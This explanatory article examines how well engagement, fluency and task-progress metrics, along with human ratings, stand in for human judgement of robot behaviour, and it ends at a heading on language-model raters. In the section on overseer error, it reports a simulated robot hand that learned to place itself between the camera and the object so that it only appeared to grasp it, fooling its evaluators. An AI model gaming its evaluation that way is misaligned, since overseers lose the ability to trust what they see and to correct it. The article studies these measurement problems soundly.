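# Engagement, fluency and task-progress metrics as substitutes for human assessment of robots

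## What robot metrics measure and whose judgement they replace

People who build, supervise or work beside robots need to know whether a robot behaves well. The most direct way to find out is to ask somebody who saw it, but asking is slow, so researchers also compute measures from sensor logs, video and task records. These include how long a person looked at the robot, how long either partner waited, how quickly the task went and how much of it was completed. How far such a measure can replace a person's judgement depends on whose judgement it is and how the measure is used.

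A robot can score well on gaze time, idle time, completion time and task progress even when the person watching would not want it to do the task that way again. For example, a robot arm puts a cup of coffee on a shelf while a person watches, ready to stop it. The arm tilts the cup while swinging it over the person's laptop, and a little coffee spills. The cup then scrapes along the shelf and pushes a glass aside before the gripper lets go. Gaze time is high because the person was worried about the laptop and never looked away from the arm. Idle time is close to zero because the arm kept moving and the person was busy pulling the laptop out of the way. Completion time is nine seconds, which is quick. Task progress is 1.0, the maximum, because the cup is on the shelf.

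In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues start from nearly the same scene. A robot carries a mug down from a cabinet to a table beside a seated person, but tilts it so far that the coffee will spill, or holds it higher above the table than the person likes. The researchers model the person as having a reward in mind, a weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi$ minus a penalty for the person's effort. The features $\phi$, such as how upright the mug is, describe the motion, and the weights $\theta$, which only the person knows, express how much each feature matters. In this model, a measure goes wrong when it omits a feature the person gives weight to, and task progress omits the mug's tilt.

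Recorded data also include a case similar to the scraped cup. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that successfully places a sphere in a bin but drags the bin with its gripper while letting go. The drag neither slowed task progress nor changed the robot's own motion, so measures of progress, path length and jerkiness did not detect it.

### Whose judgement

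The opinion that matters might belong to any of at least four people. The *user* interacts with the robot. The *observer* is a third party who rates the interaction or the robot's execution, usually from video. The *overseer* is the person whose judgement is used to approve, correct or train the robot. The *developer* has several candidate policies (a policy is the rule or network that chooses a robot's actions) and wants to know which is best over many rollouts, or recorded attempts at a task. In the cup example, the user and the overseer are the same person. With a hospital delivery robot they are probably different people, because a nurse takes the package and a technician elsewhere decides whether the robot's behaviour needs correcting.

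Observers are much easier to recruit than users, but agreement among observers is poor evidence that they have judged a user's satisfaction correctly. In *Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions from Inside and Outside*, Yanai, Murata and colleagues (2018) compared the two groups using Pepper, a humanoid robot that held two short scripted conversations with each of 24 users, one in an extroverted manner and one in an introverted manner. The users found the introverted version smoother and tended to be more satisfied with it. Fifteen observers who watched the videos tended to favour the extroverted version on satisfaction and were keener to join its conversation. The satisfaction differences narrowly missed conventional significance in both groups, so this reversal is tentative. The correlations are stronger evidence of a mismatch. The observers agreed well with one another about how satisfied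 each user was, but their estimates correlated with the users' own reports at only 0.39 for the extroverted robot and 0.12 for the introverted one, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relation.

Different people took part in the two halves of that study, so the gap could have come from the people or from where they stood. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) showed the same 24 participants every viewpoint. Through virtual-reality headsets, they watched a simulated robot pass through a group of pedestrians from overhead, from the nearest pedestrian's position and from the farthest pedestrian's position, with identical paths in each view. They rated the robot as more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's position than from overhead, but their ratings of its sociability did not differ significantly between those two views. The size of the gap therefore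 also depends on what participants are asked to rate.

Unlike users and observers who watch a clip, an overseer corrects the robot over many attempts. The overseer knows what the robot did last time and what it is supposed to be learning, and may reject a movement that a user would not mind. A measure that matches users' enjoyment or observers' impressions still needs to be tested against the overseer's judgement.

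### Four families of measure, and the search for common ones

*Engagement* measures estimate how involved a person is in an interaction, usually from gaze, speech, posture or time spent. Researchers use them in the hope that someone who keeps looking and talking is benefiting from the interaction.

*Fluency* measures describe how well a human and a robot coordinate the timing of their actions, for example by the share of a task that either one spends waiting. Researchers compute them from time-stamped records of who was active when, without considering the quality of the result.

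A *team score* records what the human and the robot achieved together, such as points in a game or minutes taken to finish a task. It usually does not show which partner was responsible for the result.

*Task progress* measures how much of a task the robot has completed, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) divides a job such as putting a banana in a box into N steps and gives 1/N for each step the robot completes in order. Other groups train a progress model, a network that estimates the fraction completed from images or video.

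Researchers have tried to agree on a shared set of metrics since at least 2006, when *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, proposed a toolkit for task-oriented mobile robots. Its social measures include engagement, measured by how long a robot takes to capture attention and how long it holds interest. The paper defines efficiency as the time taken, and effectiveness as the percentage of a mission that the team completes with the autonomy its designers intended. If a supposedly autonomous robot finishes the job but a human has to intervene 20% of the time, the system is 80% effective. The toolkit does not include fluency in the sense above.

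The 2006 paper also contains an early version of the complaint about the cup. Robot competitions at the time used a search-and-rescue arena and scored teams on, roughly, victims found minus penalties. Steinfeld and colleagues noted that such scores put no particular emphasis on how the team accomplished the mission. They wanted subjective ratings as well, from everyone with a stake in the result. In a rescue, that includes the medical team and the structural engineers, who never touch the robot but depend on the information it brings back. The paper cites a list of five roles a human may play (supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander), each of which requires different information. The overseer of a learning robot is closest to the supervisor.

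The number of metrics kept growing, and Burghart and Steinfeld (2008) collected the papers from a 2008 workshop on them in *Proceedings of Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction Workshop at ACM/IEEE HRI 2008*. By 2021, Norton, Admoni and colleagues listed dozens of measures in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, including mission progress and the number of human interventions. These measures are meant for the "problem holder", the person who gives the robot a task and monitors how it goes. Agreement on which measures to use did not keep pace. In the same year, *Test Methods and Metrics for Effective HRI in Real-World Human-Robot Teams*, by Bagchi, Marvel and colleagues (2021), still reported "few consistent test methods and metrics". In one study it describes, teams of humans and robots played capture the flag, and several measures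 of communication and robot efficiency were tested as predictors of the result. Only the robots' involvement in offensive moves predicted the outcome in all four games, and whether an overseer approves of the play is harder to predict than which team wins.

### Proxies and how researchers check them

Robot learning creates pressure to use such measures anyway. Genua and colleagues used 1,575 human judgements to compare three policies on seven tasks, with fifteen raters each scoring 105 simulated rollouts. An arm that attempts the cup task every thirty seconds makes 2,880 attempts a day. Many training methods also need a reward, the number that a learning robot is trained to increase, at every time step. At ten steps a second, one arm needs 864,000 rewards a day, which is more than any overseer can supply.

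A *proxy* is a measure that replaces the human judgement somebody wants, and the *criterion* is the human judgement researchers check it against. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), for example, the proxies include a completion score that a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) assigns throughout a rollout. In one case, the score was about 60% just after the robot lifted the object. To check their automated scores, the researchers showed people two videos side by side and asked which policy had done better. The criterion is an observer's preference, so close agreement between it and the automated scores would be little evidence of how users would judge the robot.

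*Validity* is the degree to which a measure supports the conclusion drawn from it, so it depends on the conclusion as much as on the instrument. Gaze time may be an excellent measure of where the person looked during the cup task but a bad measure of whether they liked what they saw. The human ratings used as the criterion also have limits, because a proxy has no stable target to match when raters disagree with one another.

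The usual check is to correlate the metric's scores with human ratings. In an invented example, an overseer rates five rollouts of the cup task from 1 to 5, and a progress model scores the same five.

| Rollout | What the robot did | Progress | Rank | Rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Placed the cup cleanly | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| B | Placed it after spilling and scraping | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
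| C | Placed it but left the arm in the way | 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | Held it upright over the shelf, never let go | 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| E | Knocked it over at the start | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Mean progress is 0.7 and the mean rating is 3. Rollout A's progress is 0.3 above the mean and its rating is 2 above, so it adds $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ to the sum of products. The other four rollouts add −0.3, 0.1, 0 and 1.2, for a total of 1.6. The squared deviations sum to 0.56 for progress and 10 for the ratings, so $r = 1.6/\sqrt{0.56 \times 10} \approx 0.68$.

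*Rank correlation* compares only the order. The common version, Spearman's $\rho$, applies the same formula to the ranks. Tied items share their average rank, as they do in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), so A and B both get 1.5. The result is $5.5/\sqrt{95} \approx 0.56$. This is lower than the Pearson correlation because ranking ignores how far E fell behind the rest, and E accounted for most of that correlation. Without E, Pearson falls to 0.13 and Spearman to 0.11. A respectable correlation can show little more than that the proxy separates an outright failure from the rest, and the overseer could have spotted that failure anyway.

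Five rollouts can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to give a reliable result. *H2RBench* (2026) pooled sixteen method–task pairs because rank statistics on the four methods within a single task were unstable.

Agreement with one kind of person also doesn't establish agreement with another, because correlation is not transitive. Suppose a proxy correlates at 0.7 with observers' ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.39 with the users' own, as in the extroverted condition of Yanai and colleagues. The proxy's correlation with the users' ratings can then be anywhere from −0.38 to 0.93, so the users themselves have to be asked.

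### Describing, choosing, training

How much validity a proxy needs depends on what it is used for. Describing behaviour usually requires the least. A report that a person watched the arm for nine seconds requires only that the eye tracker worked, provided nobody reads it as approval. Describing a level of performance requires more, because correlation does not detect a constant error. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated evaluation for surgical robots, treats a Pearson value near 1 as the sign of a "highly effective evaluation proxy". It also reports the average bias, which is useful because a simulator that put every success rate 20 points too low would still correlate perfectly.

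That kind of error doesn't necessarily prevent a developer from choosing the best policy. The video-based simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) ranked eight policy variants accurately but understated their success rates, which is fine for a developer who only wants the best of the eight. Choosing requires the right order, especially at the top, and a moderate correlation doesn't guarantee it. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) compared two error measures with performance in real rollouts. Lower error should go with better performance, so a strong negative correlation is desirable. Plain mean squared error had a Pearson correlation of −0.56, and picking the policy with the lowest error gave a regret (the performance lost by not picking the best policy) of 42.5. The refined measure had a correlation of −0.74 and picked the best policy, for a regret of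 zero.

For this reason many robotics groups also report a statistic called mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that it takes, for each policy, the largest real performance gap between that policy and any rival the proxy ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Swapping the best policy with the worst therefore raises the statistic much more than swapping two that perform almost equally. The choice of proxy can also change which policy ranks first. In the simulated comparison by Genua and colleagues, their own geometric quality index and a learned-progress score both put Diffusion Policy first, while path length, jerk and a vision-language judge favoured ACT, which the geometric index put last.

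Training places the greatest demands on a proxy, because it moves the policy towards whatever raises the reward, including behaviour that nobody had seen when they checked the proxy. Rollouts A and B both earn a progress reward of 1.0, so that reward does not discourage the robot from scraping the cup along the shelf. If the developer adds a bonus for speed and scraping is faster, training will favour scraping.

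## How human judgements of robots are collected and how far they can be trusted

A proxy that matches human ratings is only as useful as those ratings. Researchers collect them mainly through questionnaires, graded scores for recorded rollouts, and choices between two rollouts.

### Questionnaires

Researchers usually ask users what they thought of a robot through questionnaires made up of rating items. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) report that these questionnaires appeared in more than half of the papers at the International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction between 2016 and 2019.

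*Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) proposed the set of questionnaires now known as Godspeed. For each item, the person marks a point from 1 to 5 between two opposite words. The *Godspeed scale* entry (2024) in the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of expert-reviewed questionnaires, lists 24 word pairs in five groups. The pairs include machinelike/humanlike for anthropomorphism, inert/interactive for animacy, unkind/kind for likeability, foolish/sensible for perceived intelligence and anxious/relaxed for perceived safety.

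None of the 24 pairs concerns how well the robot did its task. The nearest is "moving rigidly/moving elegantly", which belongs to anthropomorphism, and a robot can move elegantly while failing its task. The pair artificial/lifelike appears under both anthropomorphism and animacy, so those two scores will tend to rise together whatever the robot does. In the safety group, calm is at the high end of two pairs but at the low end of quiescent/surprised, so a researcher has to reverse that item before adding it to the others.

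The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) uses single words instead of pairs. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) lists 18 words, six each for competence ("reliable"), warmth ("compassionate") and discomfort ("dangerous", "awkward"). Respondents rate how closely each word is associated with "the category robots", so a researcher assessing one particular arm has to reword the prompt. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2017), in *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction*, used the scale with people handing objects to a robot and found that the items within each attribute were still consistent with one another. The discomfort ratings would probably reflect some of what went wrong with the coffee, but a high score for "awkward" doesn't identify which movement to correct.

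Hoffman's fluency scale has eight statements about working with the robot, such as "the human-robot team worked fluently together". A team that coordinates smoothly could score well on that item and still do the job badly.

A form that users fill in at the end also gives one answer for the whole interaction, and that answer may depend too much on how the interaction ended. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot and then chose between betting on its success and betting on a fair coin, with $2 of their payment at stake. The robot seemed as reliable when it succeeded straight after a failure as when it succeeded without failing first. If questionnaire answers follow the same pattern, a good recovery could hide a mistake that the overseer would want to correct. New users may also be reacting to the robot's novelty, a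 warning from two speakers that Bagchi, Aksu and colleagues relay in *Workshop Report* (2020).

### The quality of the questionnaires

Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database check each questionnaire against 13 guidelines, such as whether its developers defined what they were measuring and reported a test of validity. RoSAS meets 11 of them. Hoffman's fluency scale meets six, according to the database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration*. The scale has a clear definition of fluency, a reliability figure and a validity test, but no factor analysis, which is a statistical check on which items measure the same thing. The reviewers also did not think the final items captured the definition. That criticism seems fair, because the definition is about the timing and meshing of actions and one of the items is "the robot was untrustworthy".

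The database gives Godspeed a score of 23%, although four of its 13 boxes are ticked, which is 31%. The checklist mostly measures how thoroughly the developers documented their work, and it gives the same credit for stating the number of items as for testing validity. A low score is therefore a reason for caution about answers to the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Schrum and colleagues reviewed how researchers use questionnaires, including ones they write themselves. A *Likert scale* is a set of related statements, such as "Most robots make poor teammates", which people answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher adds up the answers. Of the 110 conference papers reviewed, only three applied proper statistical tests to properly designed Likert scales, and 29% called a single statement a scale. One answer contains a lot of random error, which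 partly cancels out over several statements. The review recommends at least four statements per scale.

About 11% of the papers tested many individual items without allowing for the extra chance of a false positive. When Schrum and colleagues applied a strict correction to those papers, an average of 40% of the reported results were no longer significant. They stress that this doesn't refute any paper's conclusions, and they admit to similar mistakes in their own earlier work.

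The wording of a statement can also determine whether people agree with it. The review describes an experiment in which 60% of participants agreed with a positively worded question and 60% also agreed with a negative version of it. An overseer who agrees that "the robot handled the cup well" might also have agreed, if asked, that it handled the cup badly.

The usual check on a scale is *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how closely its items go together. Researchers typically accept 0.7 or more. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, the standardised version is

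$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

When the average correlation between items is only 0.3, four items give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.63 and ten items give 0.81. A long questionnaire can therefore pass a check based on alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated.

### Graded ratings of rollouts

Developers usually assess how well a robot performed a task by asking someone to score the rollout itself. The simplest score is success or failure, which leaves out much of what experts notice. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), experts graded the quality of each execution, and the success label had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with their combined grades. The experts largely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.91 between each expert and the rest of the panel.

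Written criteria help raters to grade consistently. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted successful rollouts into high, medium and low quality. When the task was to move one object near another, a medium rollout could include slight pauses and at most one collision or one drop, while several drops made it low. But a rater who follows the criteria closely will miss whatever their writer didn't think of. For example, a tilted cup would lose marks because the criteria cover the object's orientation, but it would lose the same marks over a bare table as over somebody's laptop.

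### Pairwise preferences

People often find it hard to say whether a rollout deserves a 3 or a 4 but easy to say which of two rollouts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such choices to train simulated robots and software agents in video games. The overseer watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, marked them as equal, or said they could not be compared. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average.

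To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each rollout a utility $u$, a number for how good it is. The probability that a person prefers rollout A to rollout B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(u_A-u_B))}$$

Suppose the clean placement of the cup has a utility of 2.0 and the spilled one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that people will choose the clean placement about 82% of the time. In practice, researchers observe the choices and estimate the difference in utility from them. If 15 out of 20 people choose the clean placement, the best estimate of the difference is $\ln(15/5) \approx 1.1$.

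Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the overseer answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 82% to about 79% and caps the predicted preference at 95%, however obvious the choice. Without this assumption, a single careless click on an easy pair would have a large effect on the estimates.

The model depends only on differences between utilities, so 2.0 and 0.5 give the same prediction as −8.0 and −9.5. An overseer's choices may show a reliable preference for the spilled cup over the cup knocked over at the start, but they don't record whether the overseer wants either to happen again. The model also assigns each rollout a single utility for all raters. If half the raters care about the laptop and half about speed, their votes can split evenly, which looks the same as if nobody had a preference.

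Some information never reaches the model. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that the overseer could not compare, and these may well have been the pairs people were least certain about. A two-second clip can also miss an earlier mistake, such as spilling coffee. RoboArena, which compares policies on physical robots, also uses pairwise judgements.

### Agreement between raters

Raters can agree often just because one answer is common. If two raters each say "success" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of rollouts. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Raters who also say "success" 90% of the time but agree on 95% of rollouts have a kappa of $(0.95-0.82)/(1-0.82) \approx 0.72$. The two engineers who graded rollouts as high, medium or low had a kappa of 0.85.

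For numerical ratings, researchers usually report the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between rollouts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollouts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{rollouts}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}})/k}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance, including random error, and $k$ is the number of raters whose scores the researchers average. Suppose the three variances are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.52. One rater's scores have an ICC of $1/1.72 \approx 0.58$. The average of eight raters has an ICC of $1/1.09 \approx 0.92$, although the individual raters are no more reliable.

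A published ICC means little unless the reader knows whether it describes a single rater or an average of several. *BOT-Scale* (2026), for example, reports an ICC of 0.95 for the average of eight raters, which implies about 0.70 for a single rater.

Some studies can't report agreement between scorers. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) used only one scorer per task to eliminate differences between scorers. The scorers did not know which policy they were watching, which is good practice. Using one scorer makes the scores within a task more consistent, but if that person had unusual standards, the data would not show it.

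### How unreliable ratings limit a validity study

Suppose each rating $Y$ is the true quality of the rollout, $T$, plus an error that has nothing to do with it. Reliability is then the variance of $T$ divided by the variance of $Y$. A perfect proxy would equal $T$, and its correlation with the ratings would be

$$r = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Even a perfect proxy can correlate with human ratings at only about 0.76 when their reliability is 0.58, and at about 0.97 when it is 0.95. These limits are approximate, partly because a rater who is equally strict about every rollout lowers the ICC without lowering the correlation.

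The reliability of human ratings affects how to interpret a metric's correlation with them. Suppose a progress model correlates at 0.60 with human ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.58, dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability gives an estimated correlation of 0.79 with the true quality, so much of the disagreement is rater error. If the reliability is 0.95, the estimate is 0.62, and nearly all of the disagreement comes from the model's errors. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the study reports the reliability as well as the correlation.

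The obvious way to make human scores more reliable is to use more raters. If one rater has a reliability of 0.58, averaging seven brings it to about 0.9. Averaging only reduces errors that differ from person to person. The limit that rater reliability places on a proxy's agreement with human scores also assumes that the proxy doesn't share the raters' errors. A model trained on the same raters' scores can exceed that limit by predicting their mistakes.

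### Rating live and rating from video

Someone scoring a robot in person can walk around it and hear a cup scrape, but cannot replay what happened. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) measured how often this leads to mistakes. An operator watched a physical arm try to put a green ball in a basket and scored 1,340 attempts live. A later check against recordings changed 27 of the scores. Sixteen successes became failures, six failures became successes, and five failures were assigned a different type. Ten of the 27 errors were slips in filling in the rows of the score sheet. The live scores were therefore wrong about success in only 1.6% of attempts, though these mistakes mostly favoured the robot.

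People can disagree even on simple yes/no judgements of what a robot did. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), evaluators watched physical robots without knowing which policy was running and answered yes/no questions such as "robot grasped the apple" and "robot dropped apple". Separate checkers then reviewed about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. The discrepancy was 2.31% for overall success and 6.25% for the individual questions. Judgements of quality, which can't be answered yes or no, probably differ more.

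Video allows several people to score the same rollout, but they can judge only what the camera recorded. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot that had to lower the heat under a kettle. It turned the knob up instead, but the knob stayed within the low range, so the mistake was visible only by comparing the scene before and after. Contact is also hard to see. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) gave recordings of robot attempts to 13 automated judges, and none exceeded 0.60 balanced accuracy on contact-dependent assembly tasks, where guessing gives 0.50. People may do better, but they would see the same recordings. The researchers inspected about a quarter of their examples by hand and replaced those whose original labels were wrong or ambiguous.

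Video is least reliable for finding out what the user thought. In the study by Yanai and colleagues, observers' estimates of satisfaction tracked the users' own reports poorly. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), people watched 20 silent clips of real conversations with a robot and tried to tell from the user's face and body whether the user had noticed a mistake. On average, only half of them correctly identified a clip that contained a mistake. Their agreement with one another was −0.012 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, about what guessing would produce. The missing sound made the task harder, but an overseer watching a muted camera feed has no sound either.

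### When the overseer is wrong

Raters tend to make different mistakes when recording scores, but misleading evidence can lead them all to the same wrong judgement. In that case, high agreement between raters does not show that they are right.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case. The researchers behind the preference-learning method above trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's choices between short clips. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators chose sensibly based on a flat image, but their choices rewarded a policy that had not learned to grasp. More evaluators looking at the same image would probably have made the same choice. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

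A *world model* is a network that predicts what would happen if a robot took a given action, often as a video, and developers can use it to test policies without running the robot. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), three volunteers watched videos that a world model had generated for 15 actions, all of which had failed when the robot carried them out. The volunteers classified eight, seven and eight of the 15 as successes. None of them chose "unclear", which was also an option.

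When the same volunteers watched predictions from a repaired version of the model, they classified none of the 15 failing actions as successes, and by majority vote they recognised all five successful actions they saw. They could evidently see well enough to judge the actions, but the original videos had shown them successes that never happened.

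## How engagement is measured and whether it predicts a person's own verdict

An observer can rate how involved a user looked over a few minutes of video, but a robot that adapts to its users needs a rating every second or so. Researchers therefore have observers label some of the recordings from the robot's sensors and train a model to reproduce the labels. The robot can then compute an engagement score by itself, often a number from 0 to 1. These steps usually don't involve the user's own opinion.

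Engagement doesn't imply approval. In *Explorations in Engagement for Humans and Robots*, Sidner, Lee and colleagues define it as the process by which individuals "start, maintain and end their perceived connection to one another", which would include two people having a furious argument. But their experiments give some reason to hope that engagement and approval go together. When a robot made engagement gestures, people directed their attention to it more often and also found the interactions more appropriate.

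### From camera to score

*Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (2026) builds an engagement score from fixed rules that combine the direction of the person's head, the direction of their torso and their distance from the robot. Such a score is easy to inspect, but it would also be high for the person guarding the laptop from the tilting cup.

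Del Duchetto, Baxter and Hanheide (2020), in *Are you still with me?*, used a model to find the relevant cues instead. A robot guided visitors around a museum of art and archaeology while its cameras recorded 703 interactions, about 40 hours in total. Signs and leaflets told visitors about the recording but not that the researchers were studying engagement.

Three people who knew the robot then watched video from its head camera, turning a dial as each video played to show how engaged the visitors appeared. They covered 94 videos, nearly six hours of footage. The average rank correlation between two annotators was 0.56 when the dial readings were smoothed over one second and 0.72 when they were smoothed over 26 seconds. The annotators apparently found it easier to agree that a group had lost interest during the last half-minute than to agree on the second when it happened.

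The model uses a network already trained on ordinary photographs to convert each frame into 2,048 numbers. A second network combines the numbers from ten frames, or one second of video, into a score between 0 and 1. The model is trained to match the dial reading at the end of that second. If several annotators had labelled a video, the researchers picked one annotation at random. They chose the short window so that the robot could react quickly, accepting that annotators agree less at that scale.

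On videos not used to train it, the model had a mean squared error of 0.126, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. It's hard to know how good that is, because the paper reports neither the spread of the dial readings nor the error of a constant guess. If the readings were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 0.5 would give a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, which is better than the model's. If most readings were close to 0 or 1, always answering 0.5 would give an error of nearly 0.25, and the model's 0.126 would be a large improvement.

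In a second, more encouraging test, Del Duchetto and colleagues applied the model without retraining to recordings of 54 interactions with Pepper, a different robot with a different camera. They compared moments when an interaction was under way with moments before it, after it or during a breakdown. Given one moment of each kind, the model scored the ongoing interaction higher 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the model can recognise an interaction on an unfamiliar robot. But recognising an interaction is much easier than rating how engaged someone is, and a model that only detected people would also do better than guessing. To address that objection, the researchers show three frames in which people stood near the robot without engaging with it. The model scored these frames 0.58, 0.53 and 0.19, compared with at least 0.75 for the researchers' examples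 of high engagement. The first two scores are below that level, but most people would not call them low.

The labels came from annotators, and nobody asked the visitors whether they liked the tour, so even a perfect model would predict only how an annotator would set the dial. Each score also covers everyone in view, 2.4 people on average, so a fascinated child and a bored parent would be rated the same. Both problems matter more because Del Duchetto and colleagues hope to use the score as a reward.

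### Why the same signal can mean different things

Experts can interpret the same moment of video in opposite ways. In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (Irfan, Miniota and colleagues, 2024), three researchers rated how much older adults enjoyed talking to a robot. When one participant laughed, one researcher saw high enjoyment and rated it 5 out of 5, while the other two saw frustration and rated it 2 and 3. When another participant asked the robot to make more eye contact, the ratings were 5, 1 and 2, because the request could be a sign of immersion in the conversation or a complaint. Looking away was also ambiguous, since it could mean that the person was thinking, managing whose turn it was to speak, or reacting to something the robot had said.

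The raters dealt with this partly by learning each person's habits. Crossed arms mean little if someone always sits that way, so the raters paid more attention to changes in behaviour. A model given one second of data on an unfamiliar person can't learn those habits.

Some of the differences between people follow their personalities and attitudes. In *Towards engagement models that consider individual factors in HRI* (2015), Ivaldi, Lefort and colleagues studied 56 adults who worked with iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. Three times, each person handed the robot two paper rolls, took hold of its forearms to line the rolls up, and taped them together. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but the participants believed it was acting on its own. Two weeks earlier, the participants had filled in questionnaires about extroversion and negative attitudes to robots.

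More extroverted people talked to the robot more often and for longer, with a correlation of 0.32 in both cases, but extroversion had no detectable relation to where they looked. People with more negative attitudes toward robots spent less time looking at the robot's face (−0.33) and more time looking at its hands (0.36), but their attitude had no detectable relation to how much they spoke.

A score that counts speech would therefore tend to favour extroverts. People who dislike robots would score lower if looks at the face were counted, but higher if looks at the hands were counted. Looks at the hands are ambiguous anyway, because the work happened there. In a task that took about four minutes, participants looked at the hands for an average of 162 seconds and at the face for 43.

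These correlations are modest, each accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation between people. None of the twelve main tests would pass the strict correction for multiple testing that Schrum and colleagues applied to other papers. But four of the twelve had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average.

A correlation between extroversion and talking doesn't prove that a speech-based score is biased, because the extroverts may really have been more engaged, in which case they should score higher. Ivaldi and colleagues argue that an introvert may talk less without being less engaged. That seems likely, but testing it would require a separate measure of engagement, most obviously the participant's own account.

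Culture and autism make engagement harder to estimate, since a model may be trained on people whose expressions differ from those of the people it will rate. Rudovic and colleagues developed CultureNet, which estimates the engagement of children with autism from still images of their faces. Del Duchetto and colleagues describe the model as using data from several cultures, then adapting to the target culture and the individual child. Rudovic also worked with Park and others on a model that keeps updating its estimates as it receives more data on a particular child. Such adaptation could help with a child who listens attentively but rarely looks at the speaker. It would not show whether the child likes the robot, because engagement labels don't record that.

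*Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) comes closest to studying an overseer. Eleven people taught a robot to dance, and after each attempt the robot asked whether it had performed the dance correctly. People who smiled and nodded along typically answered yes, but one person who frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away also answered yes. Three others stood almost still with the same expression throughout, even when they had identified mistakes, so an engagement score would have been almost useless for predicting their answers.

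### Observers' labels and users' own reports

The study by Irfan and colleagues also allows a direct comparison, because users gave their own opinions. In the main part of the study, 25 Swedish-speaking adults with an average age of about 75 each talked for around seven minutes to Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. A language model generated the robot's side of the conversation. Afterwards, participants rated how satisfied they were and how fun, interesting and strange the conversation felt.

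The three raters were well prepared. They were native Swedish speakers who researched human-robot interaction or user enjoyment, and they had two camera views. They spent four hours discussing three practice conversations, including how the users in them had answered the questionnaire. They then rated 590 exchanges and gave each conversation an overall enjoyment score from 1 (discomfort or frustration) to 5 (immersion or a deeper connection).

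Even so, their overall scores correlated at only 0.36 with the average of the users' four answers. With 25 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.66. Noise in the ratings explains only part of the disagreement. Reliability was 0.73 for the average of the three raters and 0.84 for the users' questionnaire, and correcting for both raises the estimated correlation to about 0.46.

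One of the largest disagreements between raters and participants involved a participant who claimed to have evidence of UFOs. The robot kept asking why they thought so. The participant asked twice to change the subject, fidgeted, and finally appealed to the experimenters. The raters gave the conversation a low score, but the participant gave it high marks on every question. Irfan and colleagues suggest that the participant may have wanted to please the researchers or been glad to talk to a robot at all.

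In the opposite case, the raters scored a conversation well but the participant scored it badly. The participant had laughed off the robot's many failures and carried on smoothly.

The users were not clearly right both times. An overseer deciding whether the robot should stop questioning people about UFOs would learn more from the raters than from the first participant's questionnaire. The second case is more worrying for anyone who relies on engagement, because a patient user can look much like a satisfied one.

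### Language models as raters

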